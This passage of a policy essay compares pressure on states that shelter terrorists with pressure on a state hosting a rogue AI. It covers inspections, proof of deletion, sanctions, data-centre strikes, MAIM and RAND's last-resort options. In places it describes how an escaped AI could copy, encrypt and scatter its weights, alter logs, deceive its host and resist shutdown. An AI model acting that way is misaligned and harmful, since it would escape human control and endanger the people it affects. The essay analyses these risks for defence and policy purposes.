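An arrest is a poor test of restraint because a government gets credit for it immediately and can quietly reverse it later. Pakistan mostly held these men under preventive detention laws, which do not require a criminal charge, so judges had little reason to keep them in custody. It would have been harder for Pakistan to feign compliance with a demand for charges and trial dates. Pakistan convicted Saeed only in 2020, under pressure from FATF.

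In May 2002 gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at an Indian army camp in Jammu. Musharraf then assured Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, that he would permanently end militants' crossings into Indian-controlled Kashmir. India suggested joint patrols to verify this, while Pakistan preferred neutral observers, whom India has long refused to accept in Kashmir. Neither arrangement came about, so India counted the crossings itself and Pakistan disputed the figures. India threatened war if Pakistan broke the promise, but it could not keep its army on the border indefinitely and began withdrawing in October.

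### What the Taliban promised at Doha

The United States and the Taliban signed the Doha Agreement in Qatar's capital on February 29, 2020. The opening lines, which appear in ReliefWeb's *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020), promise "guarantees and enforcement mechanisms" against the use of Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. The UN Security Council (2020) circulated the full text, in which the Taliban made five commitments:

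1. They would not allow any group or individual, including al-Qaeda, to use Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies.
2. They would tell those who posed such a threat that they had no place in Afghanistan, and would order Taliban members not to cooperate with them.
3. They would stop such groups from recruiting, training and raising money, and would "not host them".
4. They would handle requests for asylum or residence so that the applicants posed no threat.
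5. They would not give people who posed a threat documents with which to enter Afghanistan.

The commitments do not include expelling al-Qaeda or cutting ties with it, although Secretary of State Mike Pompeo described them days before the signing as promises of "severing ties with terrorists", according to HSToday, an American security news site. The ban on hosting covers only people who threaten the United States and its allies, and the Taliban could argue that an al-Qaeda member who stays quietly at home is not a threat.

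The agreement also does not define "allies." Pakistan has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2004, so each Pakistani Taliban attack from Afghan soil could be read as a breach, though the Afghan Taliban would be unlikely to accept that.

The public text does not provide for inspectors, reports or a body to settle disputes. Its "enforcement mechanisms" amounted to the American withdrawal. The UN Security Council's *Eleventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2020) says the troops were to leave in stages over 14 months, on condition that the Taliban complied. It also mentions confidential arrangements, which apparently cover future American counterterrorism work in Afghanistan. These may include ways of checking the pledge, but other governments cannot use them because they have not seen the terms.

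The Monitoring Team also found that the Taliban regularly consulted al-Qaeda during the negotiations and guaranteed that they would honour the two groups' historical ties. Al-Qaeda may not have fully trusted this guarantee. The team received information that al-Qaeda operatives attacked the American base at Bagram in December 2019 because they feared the deal would require the Taliban to break with al-Qaeda.

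Dawn's *Al Qaeda present in 15 Afghan provinces* reports that UN monitors found al-Qaeda in at least 15 Afghan provinces in 2021. The United States kept withdrawing anyway. The Taliban took Kabul that August, and the last American troops left two weeks later. Until then, the United States could have halted the withdrawal as a penalty, but sending an army back after it had left would have meant another invasion.

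The United States could still withhold things the Taliban wanted, including diplomatic recognition and an end to UN sanctions. In 2026, the Security Council voted unanimously to keep those sanctions in place and extend the Monitoring Team's mandate for a year, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026).

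### The killing of al-Zawahiri

Early on July 31, 2022, an American drone fired two missiles at a house in central Kabul and killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, on the balcony. The CIA had followed his family to the house and watched it for months. American officials said that senior members of the Haqqani network, whose leader was the Taliban's interior minister, had known he was there and moved his relatives after the strike.

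Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the Taliban had grossly violated the Doha Agreement by sheltering Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda. The Taliban replied that they had known nothing of his arrival or stay. They promised to investigate but have not published any findings. They also accused the United States of violating the agreement with the strike that killed him, since the agreement commits it to refrain from using force against Afghanistan's territorial integrity. Nobody had the authority to decide between the two accusations.

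The Taliban's denial is hard to believe, at least for the movement as a whole. The Haqqanis may have hidden al-Zawahiri from other Taliban leaders, but a pledge that binds only some of a government's ministers isn't worth much. Nothing in the public agreement helped the Americans discover the breach. They found him through the same kind of intelligence work that had led them to bin Laden, and few governments could have done it.

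### What UN monitors have found since

The Monitoring Team relies mainly on information from governments. The UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) notes that a UN cash shortage severely limited the team's travel that year. Some members reached Kabul and talked to Taliban officials, but they had no power to search houses or camps.

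The Taliban told the team that there were no current or former al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan and that they were complying fully with the Doha Agreement. The team disagreed, reporting in December 2025 that the Taliban hosted and supported al-Qaeda while tightly controlling its activities, and that senior commanders were living in Kabul. It also reported that al-Qaeda's strength had not changed since earlier reports. Over about a year, several of those earlier reports had together identified al-Qaeda training camps in 12 of the country's 34 provinces, according to Long War Journal's *Al Qaeda expands its network of training camps in Afghanistan*.

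By February 2026 no UN member state supported the Taliban's claim that Afghanistan was free of terrorist groups, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). The team thought al-Qaeda still wanted to carry out spectacular attacks abroad, and expected any foreign operations by the group's South Asian branch to be unclaimed or deniable, to avoid embarrassing the Taliban.

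According to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the next report, in mid-2026, described a new al-Qaeda camp in Nuristan province and Afghan identity cards issued to leaders of the group's South Asian branch. At Doha the Taliban had agreed not to give dangerous people documents "to enter Afghanistan", but these men were already there, so the cards show how easily a host can get around a loosely worded promise.

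The latest report on the Taliban came out on December 3, 2026. According to Afghan Paper, a Persian-language news site, one government estimated that al-Qaeda had no more than 100 members in Afghanistan, including 15 Arabs, and believed the Taliban had made them stay in their homes. Another government supplied the locations of suspected training camps. The report's team studied several years of satellite images and saw construction with no obvious civilian purpose, but could not confirm what the sites were, which a single visit by inspectors might have established.

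Rahmati (2026), in *UN Report Finds Al-Qaeda and Other Militant Groups Afghanistan*, reports that al-Qaeda's leaders remain in Kabul. According to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UN* (2026), the UN team found that the Taliban firmly control the country. That control makes it difficult for the Taliban to claim they are too weak to act against men living in the capital.

Three days later the Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, rejected the report. He said publishing such reports undermines the UN's standing and credibility, according to Ariana News' *Islamic Emirate rejects latest UN report on Afghanistan* (2026). Afghan Islamic Press' *Afghanistan rejects report of UN Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) points out that the team also mentioned some positive developments.

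The Taliban have some grounds for complaint about the team's reports. Much of the evidence comes from governments that the team does not name, some of them hostile to the Taliban, and Pakistan's ambassador chairs the committee that receives the reports. In 2023 the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center judged al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and Pakistan to be at a historic low. These are reasons to doubt the reported numbers and camps, but the al-Zawahiri strike had already discredited the Taliban's claim that al-Qaeda has no presence at all. The denial also prevents the Taliban from taking credit for any restraint they impose, because they can't show inspectors how they control al-Qaeda members while denying that any are there.

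### Quiet can mean control or waiting

A promise to restrain a group is harder to check than a promise to hand over suspects. When the two Lockerbie suspects landed in the Netherlands, everyone could see that Libya had handed them over. A state that promises restraint must keep preventing the group from acting, and outsiders can mostly see only that nothing has happened.

Large terrorist attacks are rare even when nobody restrains the group. Suppose that a group left to itself would attack abroad once every four years on average, at random times. It would still get through a two-year period without an attack about 61 percent of the time. An observer who began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the host was fully restraining the group should, after two quiet years, raise that figure only to about 62 percent:

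0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61) ≈ 0.62

Ten quiet years would raise it to about 92 percent. But this assumes that an unrestrained group would keep trying to attack. If such a group is instead waiting, perhaps to rebuild or to spare its host trouble, it will be quiet too, and the observer learns nothing from the silence.

Observers therefore need to look at recruitment, training and the movement of money, which are better signs of what the group is preparing than attacks are. The Taliban promised to stop all three. The UN Security Council reported in 2025 that al-Qaeda's de facto leader, Sayf al-Adl, had called Afghanistan a safe haven in 2024 and urged loyal members to go there to train. This looks more like the behavior of a group that is waiting than of one that has given up. The reported house confinement is harder to interpret, since the Taliban could be restraining these men, protecting them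 or keeping them in reserve.

### What a government hosting an AI could promise

A government hosting a rogue AI might likewise offer to contain it instead of shutting it down. Inspectors could detect a data centre more easily than a safe house, because it is bigger and uses far more electricity. But the government could sincerely believe it had contained the AI and be wrong, whereas the Taliban presumably know whether they are restraining al-Qaeda.

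In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed scheme for monitoring AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Their draft treaty is meant to stop the training of more powerful systems rather than to contain one that has escaped, but many of the checks would be the same.

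| The host's promise | How inspectors would check it | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| To declare all its AI chips | Compare the list with sales records, power use and intelligence | Largely, for big clusters; not for a few hidden servers |
| To open its data centres | Count chips, seal equipment and stay on site | Yes, if the host keeps cooperating |
| To cut the AI off from networks | Trace and disconnect cables, search for radio and satellite links | Yes, for one known building |
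| To run only permitted programs | Examine records and repeat a sample of the computations | Partly |
| To delete the AI | Wipe or destroy the storage devices | Yes, for devices they have; never for every copy |

#### Chip inventories

Scher and colleagues propose locating chips by combining mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. This should work reasonably well for the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, but less well for the far smaller number needed to run a copy.

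Their draft would ban more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, or 80 each. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could run a copy. A pledge to contain a rogue AI would therefore need a much lower limit, which would bring many ordinary businesses and universities under inspection.

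#### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors could start work as soon as a host let them in, using familiar arms-control tools such as serial numbers, seals and cameras. Their presence also makes it easier to reimpose a penalty, because expelling them is a breach that everyone can see. Other governments knew within days when North Korea expelled UN nuclear inspectors in December 2002, whereas nobody got a comparable warning when al-Zawahiri moved to Kabul.

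#### Network isolation

Disconnecting one data centre is simple enough, but keeping it disconnected is harder if the host wants to use the AI. Someone has to carry the AI's answers out of the building, and those answers could include code that does harm elsewhere.

Cutting a whole country off from the internet would be even less reliable. Afghanistan lost its connection for about 48 hours in October 2025, yet the local branch of Islamic State seemed to publish its propaganda as usual. UN monitors concluded that the group was either working from abroad or using commercial satellite links.

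#### Checks on what the chips are computing

Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. That check is not enough to verify a host's pledge, because a rogue AI and a permitted customer-service chatbot are both existing models. Inspectors would also have to establish which model was running. They could record some of its inputs and outputs and repeat the computations on their own machines with the approved weights. If the results did not match, the site was running something other than the approved model. This method is practical for a sample of work at a cooperative site, but no government has used it to police another government.

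Some chips can already produce a signed statement about the software loaded on them. Researchers showed in 2025 that a person with physical access to a server could forge such statements using cheap equipment, and a host government always has physical access. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips, which engineers have yet to develop. Until it is available, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous access to the hardware.

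#### Proof of deletion

Inspectors can prove that a particular device no longer holds the weights. They can shred it, or fill its whole memory with random data and make it send everything back. A device that returns all the data correctly has no room left for anything else, provided the inspectors know its true capacity.

Inspectors cannot prove that no other device holds a copy of the AI. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium a reactor should have produced with the amount in storage, because making more takes fuel and time. Copying a file uses up no material and leaves the original unchanged, so there is no total to check against. A thousand-gigabyte file would fit on a pocket-sized drive and take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Its owner can encrypt it so that it looks like random data, and split it among several countries. Logs might show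 that someone made a copy, but a clean log doesn't prove that nobody did, because the host or the AI could have altered it.

A host could credibly promise only that no copy is running on the machines inspectors can see, and that it will let them look for other machines. A stored copy can do nothing until someone loads it onto chips, so controlling the chips would still reduce the danger. Inspections would have to continue for as long as anyone might have kept a copy.

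## What could be done to a state that hosts a rogue AI

A government that found a rogue AI running in another country could use most of the measures used against Libya, Afghanistan and Pakistan. But an AI differs from a human fugitive in ways that change what those measures can achieve.

The biggest difference is that an AI can be copied. Libya no longer had the Lockerbie suspects once it handed them over, but a state that hands over an AI's weights still has them unless it deletes its own copy. Anyone else with a copy would still have the weights too.

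A rogue AI's dependence on compute helps the coercing state. Unlike a person hiding in a cave, a large AI model needs specialised chips, steady power and cooling to run. Cutting off any of these stops the copies that rely on them, although a stored copy needs none of them.

An AI may also be much more useful to its host. A Taliban envoy said that most Taliban officials wanted bin Laden gone because he caused them so much trouble. An AI that wrote software, designed weapons or earned money might have few opponents inside the host government, and the longer the government relied on the AI, the harder it would be to give up.

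Finally, the AI could help the host resist. It might look for ways around sanctions, draft the government's replies and defend the network it runs on. In early 2026 METR still listed strategic judgment and modelling adversaries among AI agents' weak points, but agents may have improved since. Accepting this help is also risky for the host, which can't be sure the AI's advice serves its interests. If a coercing state has evidence that the AI has deceived its host, it should show the host that evidence, preferably in private.

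### What to demand

| Demand | If the host has the only copy | If copies exist elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shut it down | Stops the AI until someone restarts it | Removes one base, perhaps the largest |
| Hand over the weights | Does not stop it unless the host also deletes its copy | Helps investigators recognise the other copies |
| Isolate it | Contains it, but the host can go on using it | Separates this copy from the others |
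| Let us inspect | Shows whether the host has done what it promised | May show where the other copies went |

Demanding that the host hand over the AI's weights would achieve much less than demanding the extradition of a person. Investigators could study the model for weaknesses and for signs that would help them find it on other machines. But if the AI escaped from a company in the coercing state, that company probably already has the original weights. The demand would also look suspicious, because the coercing state might want to use such a valuable and dangerous system itself. The host's network logs would often be less controversial to request and more useful, since they might show where the AI had sent copies.

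Isolation is probably the easiest demand for the host to accept, because the host can keep the AI. This makes isolation a good first step but a poor final settlement. A sensible order would be to disconnect the machines, preserve the logs, let inspectors in, and then shut the system down and erase it. A host that can't reliably disconnect the machines should cut the power immediately, even if this destroys some evidence.

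Unlike bin Laden, a rogue AI could be in several countries at once, with a copy running in each. Each host could argue that shutting down its own copy would be pointless while the others kept running, and that it would lose a useful system while its rivals kept theirs. The coercing state would therefore have to make the same demand of every known host, and might have to promise each one that the others would act at the same time.

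A country could also offer the host reliable access to an ordinary AI in return for giving up the rogue one. Scher and colleagues present a similar incentive for joining their draft treaty, which would let countries keep using AI chips for permitted purposes as long as inspectors could monitor them. Such an offer would cost a rich country little, but if it were too generous, other governments might shelter a rogue AI to get the same deal.

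### Chip and cloud cut-offs

If the host refuses, the coercing state can apply pressure in several ways, listed here in rising order of force.

| Tool | What it acts on | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud cut-offs | New chips, spare parts, software support and rented computing | Chip-making countries and companies; cloud companies |
| Financial sanctions | The income of the government and of data-centre owners | The United States, the EU, the UN Security Council and large banks |
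| Network isolation | The AI's connections to other machines | The host's telecoms companies; cable and satellite operators |
| Cyber sabotage | Software and equipment in the data centre | Intelligence agencies and armed forces |
| Strikes | Buildings, chips and power supply | Armed forces |
| War | The host government itself | Armed forces, often of several allies |

Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other places dominate the supply of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Their governments could stop sales to the host quickly and without violence. But chips already in the country would keep working for years, much as Libya's oil industry kept running on parts from junkyards under the UN equipment ban. A chip embargo would limit how many copies the host could run and how far it could improve the AI, but would not turn off the copies it already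 had. Smugglers or a rival supplier could weaken those limits.

Cloud companies have more immediate control, because they can close an account on machines they own. But they must first know which accounts the AI is using, and it might rent under many names or use stolen accounts. If the machines are in the host state, its government could also send police to stop the staff from switching them off.

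Future chips might give suppliers more control. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences, and "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Their draft treaty includes neither. Governments would have to agree to install such devices before a crisis, and a rogue AI that learned to trigger them could do enormous damage.

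### Financial sanctions

Sanctions could target the host government, the data centre's owner or the company that supplies its electricity. The owner may be the best target, because a private company with foreign bank accounts and customers has more to lose than a government that already trades little with the state imposing the sanctions. The owner might shut down the machines or lobby ministers to shut them down.

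An AI that earns money could offset a host state's losses from sanctions. North Korea, one of the most heavily sanctioned countries, stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025, according to the FBI. A state hosting an AI skilled at hacking might be able to do the same, and sanctions could then make the state even more dependent on the AI.

Sanctions also usually work by gradually worsening the host's situation until it changes its policy. That delay was tolerable when the demand was to put two suspects on trial, but an AI can keep copying itself while the host decides. Financial pressure therefore seems better suited to getting a host to accept long-term inspections than to stopping an AI that is still spreading.

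### Network isolation

The host state can isolate an AI much more precisely than outsiders can, because it can disconnect a single building. Foreign governments would have to cut or filter the whole country's links, which would also disrupt its banks, hospitals and businesses. Even then, the AI could still reach every machine on the domestic network.

Cutting a country's internet links from outside could work reasonably well against a small country with few connections, though satellite links would remain a weakness. It would be much less effective against a large country with many land borders. It would also make negotiations and remote monitoring harder, and it could not recover copies of the AI that had already left the country.

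### Cyber sabotage

The best-known precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together. The attack killed nobody and started no war, but Iran replaced the equipment and kept enriching uranium.

Sabotage appeals to governments because they can deny it, and the host can avoid retaliating by pretending that nothing happened. But a rogue AI might be an expert hacker that constantly monitors its own machines. A failed attack would also reveal to the AI that it had been found. After American missiles missed bin Laden in 1998, he began changing where he slept, and an AI might respond by sending out more copies of itself. An agency planning sabotage would therefore want to locate any existing copies first.

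### Strikes on data centres

On March 2, 2026, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran had launched the drones after the United States and Israel went to war with it. The strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Citing Reuters, The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* called the strike in the Emirates the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre.

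By early August Iran and the United States had hit at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard had published a list of 29 technology sites it meant to attack. On July 21 it struck Amazon's data centre in Bahrain again, saying the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

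The attacks showed that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for months. An insurance executive told CNN that data centres are effectively giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. In September AWS told customers it could not restore data they had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its zones in the Emirates, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS divides each region into zones so that one can take over if another fails, but the damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once.

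A strike would destroy the chips and whatever was stored beside them, which might greatly reduce what a rogue AI could do, but it would eliminate the AI only if every copy was in the same place. An AI with a copy abroad could carry on there, just as customers who had copies in other regions could.

An attack on a data centre would also harm its other users. Banks and government bodies relied on the damaged services, according to The National (2026), and a political scientist quoted by CNN said that a data centre can hold both military and commercial data. The attacker would need a claim of self-defence and would have to show that the harm to these users was proportionate. Cutting the electricity supply might spare the building, but it would affect even more people if homes and hospitals shared the same lines.

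Host states can also make data centres harder to bomb by building them underground, though these would still need power and cooling from the surface. The Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

#### Iran's nuclear sites

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for repeated strikes on a technology that a government values highly. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of the programme's facilities, and American aircraft joined in nine days later, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back one to two years.

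The strikes damaged Iran's large, fixed equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspection agency. The agency could no longer verify where Iran was keeping about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which would fit in a few vehicles.

On February 28, 2026, eight months after the American strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, again citing its nuclear programme. In July the United States attacked the construction site of a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. The Revolutionary Guard said it had hit the Amazon data centre in Bahrain in response, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). A host state can therefore retaliate against the coercing state's computing infrastructure, even in a third country.

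An AI's chips are like Iran's centrifuges and its weights are like the uranium, except that weights are easier to move and anyone who has them can copy them. Destroying the chips could still gain time, since a host under embargo would struggle to replace thousands of them. But the Iranian case suggests that a government considering a strike should plan what to do afterward, including how to get inspectors back in.

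### War

An invasion is the only way to search an unwilling country thoroughly. Soldiers could occupy the data centres, seize the storage devices and question the engineers, but they would probably arrive too late to secure every copy of the AI's weights. Bin Laden escaped from Afghanistan by an unguarded mountain route, and the weights could leave over any working network connection or on a drive in a traveller's pocket.

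Overthrowing the government would also remove the people who know where the machines are and can order them shut down. An invasion makes sense, if at all, only when the AI depends on large computing clusters in the host state and the invader has a plan for the copies elsewhere.

### The sabotage-deterrence proposal

The best-known plan for using such tools against an AI project comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state seems close to building AI far superior to humans, its rivals will sabotage the project first, for fear that the state would use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the "mutual assured destruction"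 of nuclear war.

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with spying on the rival project, followed by covert sabotage. If that fails, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physically attack data centres, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. At the extreme, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to make this ladder clear in advance so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would put fewer civilians at risk.

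Critics doubt that the threat would be reliable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could easily misjudge a rival's progress, and might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when there is little doubt that it happened, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike before the danger appears, using intelligence that may be wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply in effect that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other, so the choice is between managing the threat and ignoring it.

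MAIM is mostly meant to deter states from finishing powerful AI projects. It fits a host less well, because demanding that a state stop sheltering a rogue AI is compellence. Sabotage that ruins months of training can delay a new model, but an existing AI can keep running without further training. Its escalation ladder is still useful as a list of steps and a reminder to announce them early, since a host that knows what will follow a refusal is less likely to mistake a limited attack for an attempt to overthrow it.

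### Protective Actions in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow force to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Article XII would let a member state take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone, anywhere, was developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware.

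The article sets limits on them:

- except in an emergency, states must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council;
- the action must be necessary and proportionate, and must minimise harm to civilians where practical;
- the attacker may not use it to seize territory or change the government;
- the attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop;
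- the action must end once the treaty's members certify that the activity has ceased, or the host verifiably gives up or destroys the chips.

These limits address several problems that weakened earlier demands. Bush's demands of the Taliban had no clear end point, whereas Article XII would require a public statement of what would end the attack. The ban on regime change is meant to reassure a host that it can survive by complying. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified action, and an Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

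The promise depends on the states that make it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine the Council punishing either of them. A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to these terms and could treat action against it as ordinary aggression. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence, but that right normally requires an armed attack, and many governments would reject a claim based on what an AI might do in future.

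The article might also not cover a rogue AI. It covers superintelligence, so it would not clearly apply to a state that sheltered a less capable system, even one that was attacking hospitals. A host could also say that it was only running a model someone else had built, not developing one. Governments that wanted the treaty to cover sheltering would need to add a duty to report, isolate and shut down any AI that has escaped human control.

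### RAND's three last resorts

If pressure on host states fails and the AI spreads around the world, the remaining options are much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes that a rogue AI is spreading globally and poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the American government.

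The first option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear warhead exploded in space, which can damage electronics on the ground. But an ordinary metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably think they were under attack and might fire back. Vermeer also warns that the pulse might hurt people more than the AI, because it could cripple the electricity and communications they would need to fight it.

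The second option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disrupt the routing of traffic between networks, disrupt the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect physical links. It would need the cooperation of large network companies, many of which are outside its borders. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the directory have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable AI could bypass the directory by using numerical addresses. The physical links include more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove the remaining copies without using the internet.

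The third option is specialised AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue system and delete it. The hunter might run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But controls strict enough to keep the hunter safe might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without them it could become a second rogue AI.

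Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be a reliable solution, although specialised AI looks somewhat more promising. Vermeer leaves out local measures, but suggests that cutting power to a known data centre or region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. This is a strong argument for acting through host states while the AI is still in only a few known locations.

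### A small state with one data centre

Suppose a small country has one large data centre, which an American company built and helps to run. A rogue AI has rented much of it through a local firm. The government finds out but lets the AI stay, because the rent is high and the victims are abroad.

The coercing state should begin with evidence that the AI is there and responsible for particular attacks. In *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise about rogue AI agents, RAND found that identifying the source was key to shaping the international response. The coercing state could then ask the government to isolate the machines and admit inspectors, and offer to replace some of the lost rent. It would contact the American company at the same time, since the company might be able to close the account itself.

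The government would have few good reasons to refuse. It can't replace the chips or maintain the site for long without foreign suppliers, and its other industries need foreign banks. Gulf states have already accepted this kind of dependence. According to CNN, they promised to give up Chinese technology as a condition of their AI investments with the United States. Threatening to end the company's support would probably achieve more than a missile strike, and it would leave the banks' data intact.

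If China or another chip-making state offered supplies and a veto at the Security Council, the host could hold out much longer, as Pakistan did over Masood Azhar. The coercing state might then have to bargain with the protector, perhaps by giving it a place on the inspection team so it could check that nobody was stealing the AI.

Even full cooperation by the host state might not end the danger. If the logs showed that the AI had sent its weights to three other countries, the coercing state would have shut down one base and learned where else to look. That would still be worthwhile, especially if the first host had supplied most of the AI's compute.

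### A nuclear power with its own chips

Now suppose the host is a large, nuclear-armed state that makes its own chips, and its security services are using the AI and believe they control it. An embargo on chips would do little, because the host can make more. Sanctions could hurt both sides, and the host could retaliate by withholding goods that the sanctioning state needs. Outsiders could not cut the country off from the internet for long.

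Invasion is out of the question. Sabotage remains possible, but the host might see it as an attack on its defences, particularly if military systems shared the data centre. A missile strike would be far more dangerous. In May 2025, the conflict between India and Pakistan escalated in only four days from strikes on militant sites to attacks on air bases, even though neither country was trying to destroy something on which the other's military power depended.

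The coercing state's best argument would be that the AI also threatens its host. The coercing state could privately share evidence that the system had disobeyed orders, hidden copies of itself or attacked the host's networks. The host's scientists would need to check this evidence themselves, since their government would suspect a trick to make it give up a strategic advantage. Demanding the weights would confirm that suspicion. A request to isolate the AI and let the host's experts test it would be easier to accept. Both states could also agree to inspect comparable systems in each other's countries.

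If the host still refused, the coercing state could turn from compellence to deterrence. It could warn that it would treat any serious attack by the AI as an attack by the host, regardless of the law on attribution. The United States gave the Taliban a similar warning in June 2001, but the warning failed. A nuclear power has much more to lose than the Taliban did and better means of controlling what happens on its territory, so it might take the warning more seriously. But it would also have to be able to restrain the AI, and it might not discover that it couldn't until the first attack took place.

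## How fast governments would act

A government that has just been attacked can usually take some action within weeks, but making a host state comply has generally taken years, when it has worked at all. Bin Laden used the three years after the embassy bombings to prepare the September 11 attacks. Unlike a person, an AI could also copy itself during such a delay, even if it lasted only a few weeks.

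### From trigger to result

The table separates the time to the first action from the time until the host did what the coercing state wanted.

| Case | Start of the clock | First action | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1998 | Al-Qaeda bombs two US embassies | 13 days: missile strikes | None: the Taliban kept bin Laden |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 26 days: bombing | None: the Taliban lost Kabul after 63 days |
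| Pakistan, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 2 days: seven US requests | 3 days: Musharraf accepted all seven |
| Pakistan, 2010–2011 | CIA finds bin Laden's compound | Almost 9 months: US raid | Not requested |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Pahalgam attack | 1 day: India suspends a treaty; 15 days: strikes | None: the militant groups survived |
| Libya, 1991–1999 | US and British demand for the Lockerbie suspects | 4 months: UN sanctions | 7 years 4 months: Libya hands them over |
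| Pakistan, 2009–2019 | India's first request to list Azhar | About 10 years: UN listing | None: Azhar has not stood trial |
| Pakistan, 2018–2022 | Nomination for the FATF grey list | 4 months: grey listing | 4 years 4 months: FATF finds both action plans substantially complete |

Governments used force within a month when they could decide alone and thought they knew where the target was. The raid on bin Laden took longer because nobody was sure he was in the compound. The longest delays came when the state applying pressure needed someone else's agreement, such as China's to put Masood Azhar on the UN sanctions list or Qaddafi's to hand over the Lockerbie suspects for trial.

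The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Libya's handover took more than ten years if counted from the bombing, which includes the almost three years investigators needed to charge anyone. The table also probably makes compliance look slower than it usually is, because it covers famous disputes, and historians seldom study cases in which a host quietly gives someone up after a telephone call.

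A host government can act quickly when the demand is for specific actions that its leader can order, as Pakistan did in September 2001. A demand to disconnect one data centre is more like the demands made of Pakistan than the demand that Libya hand over the Lockerbie suspects.

### How fast an AI could spread

Copying is the quickest step. A model that fills one terabyte contains 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits a second:

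8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The United States took 13 days to fire its missiles in 1998. In that time, one such line could have sent about 1,400 copies, one after another. In practice, other users would share the line, and its owner might limit outgoing traffic or notice the transfers.

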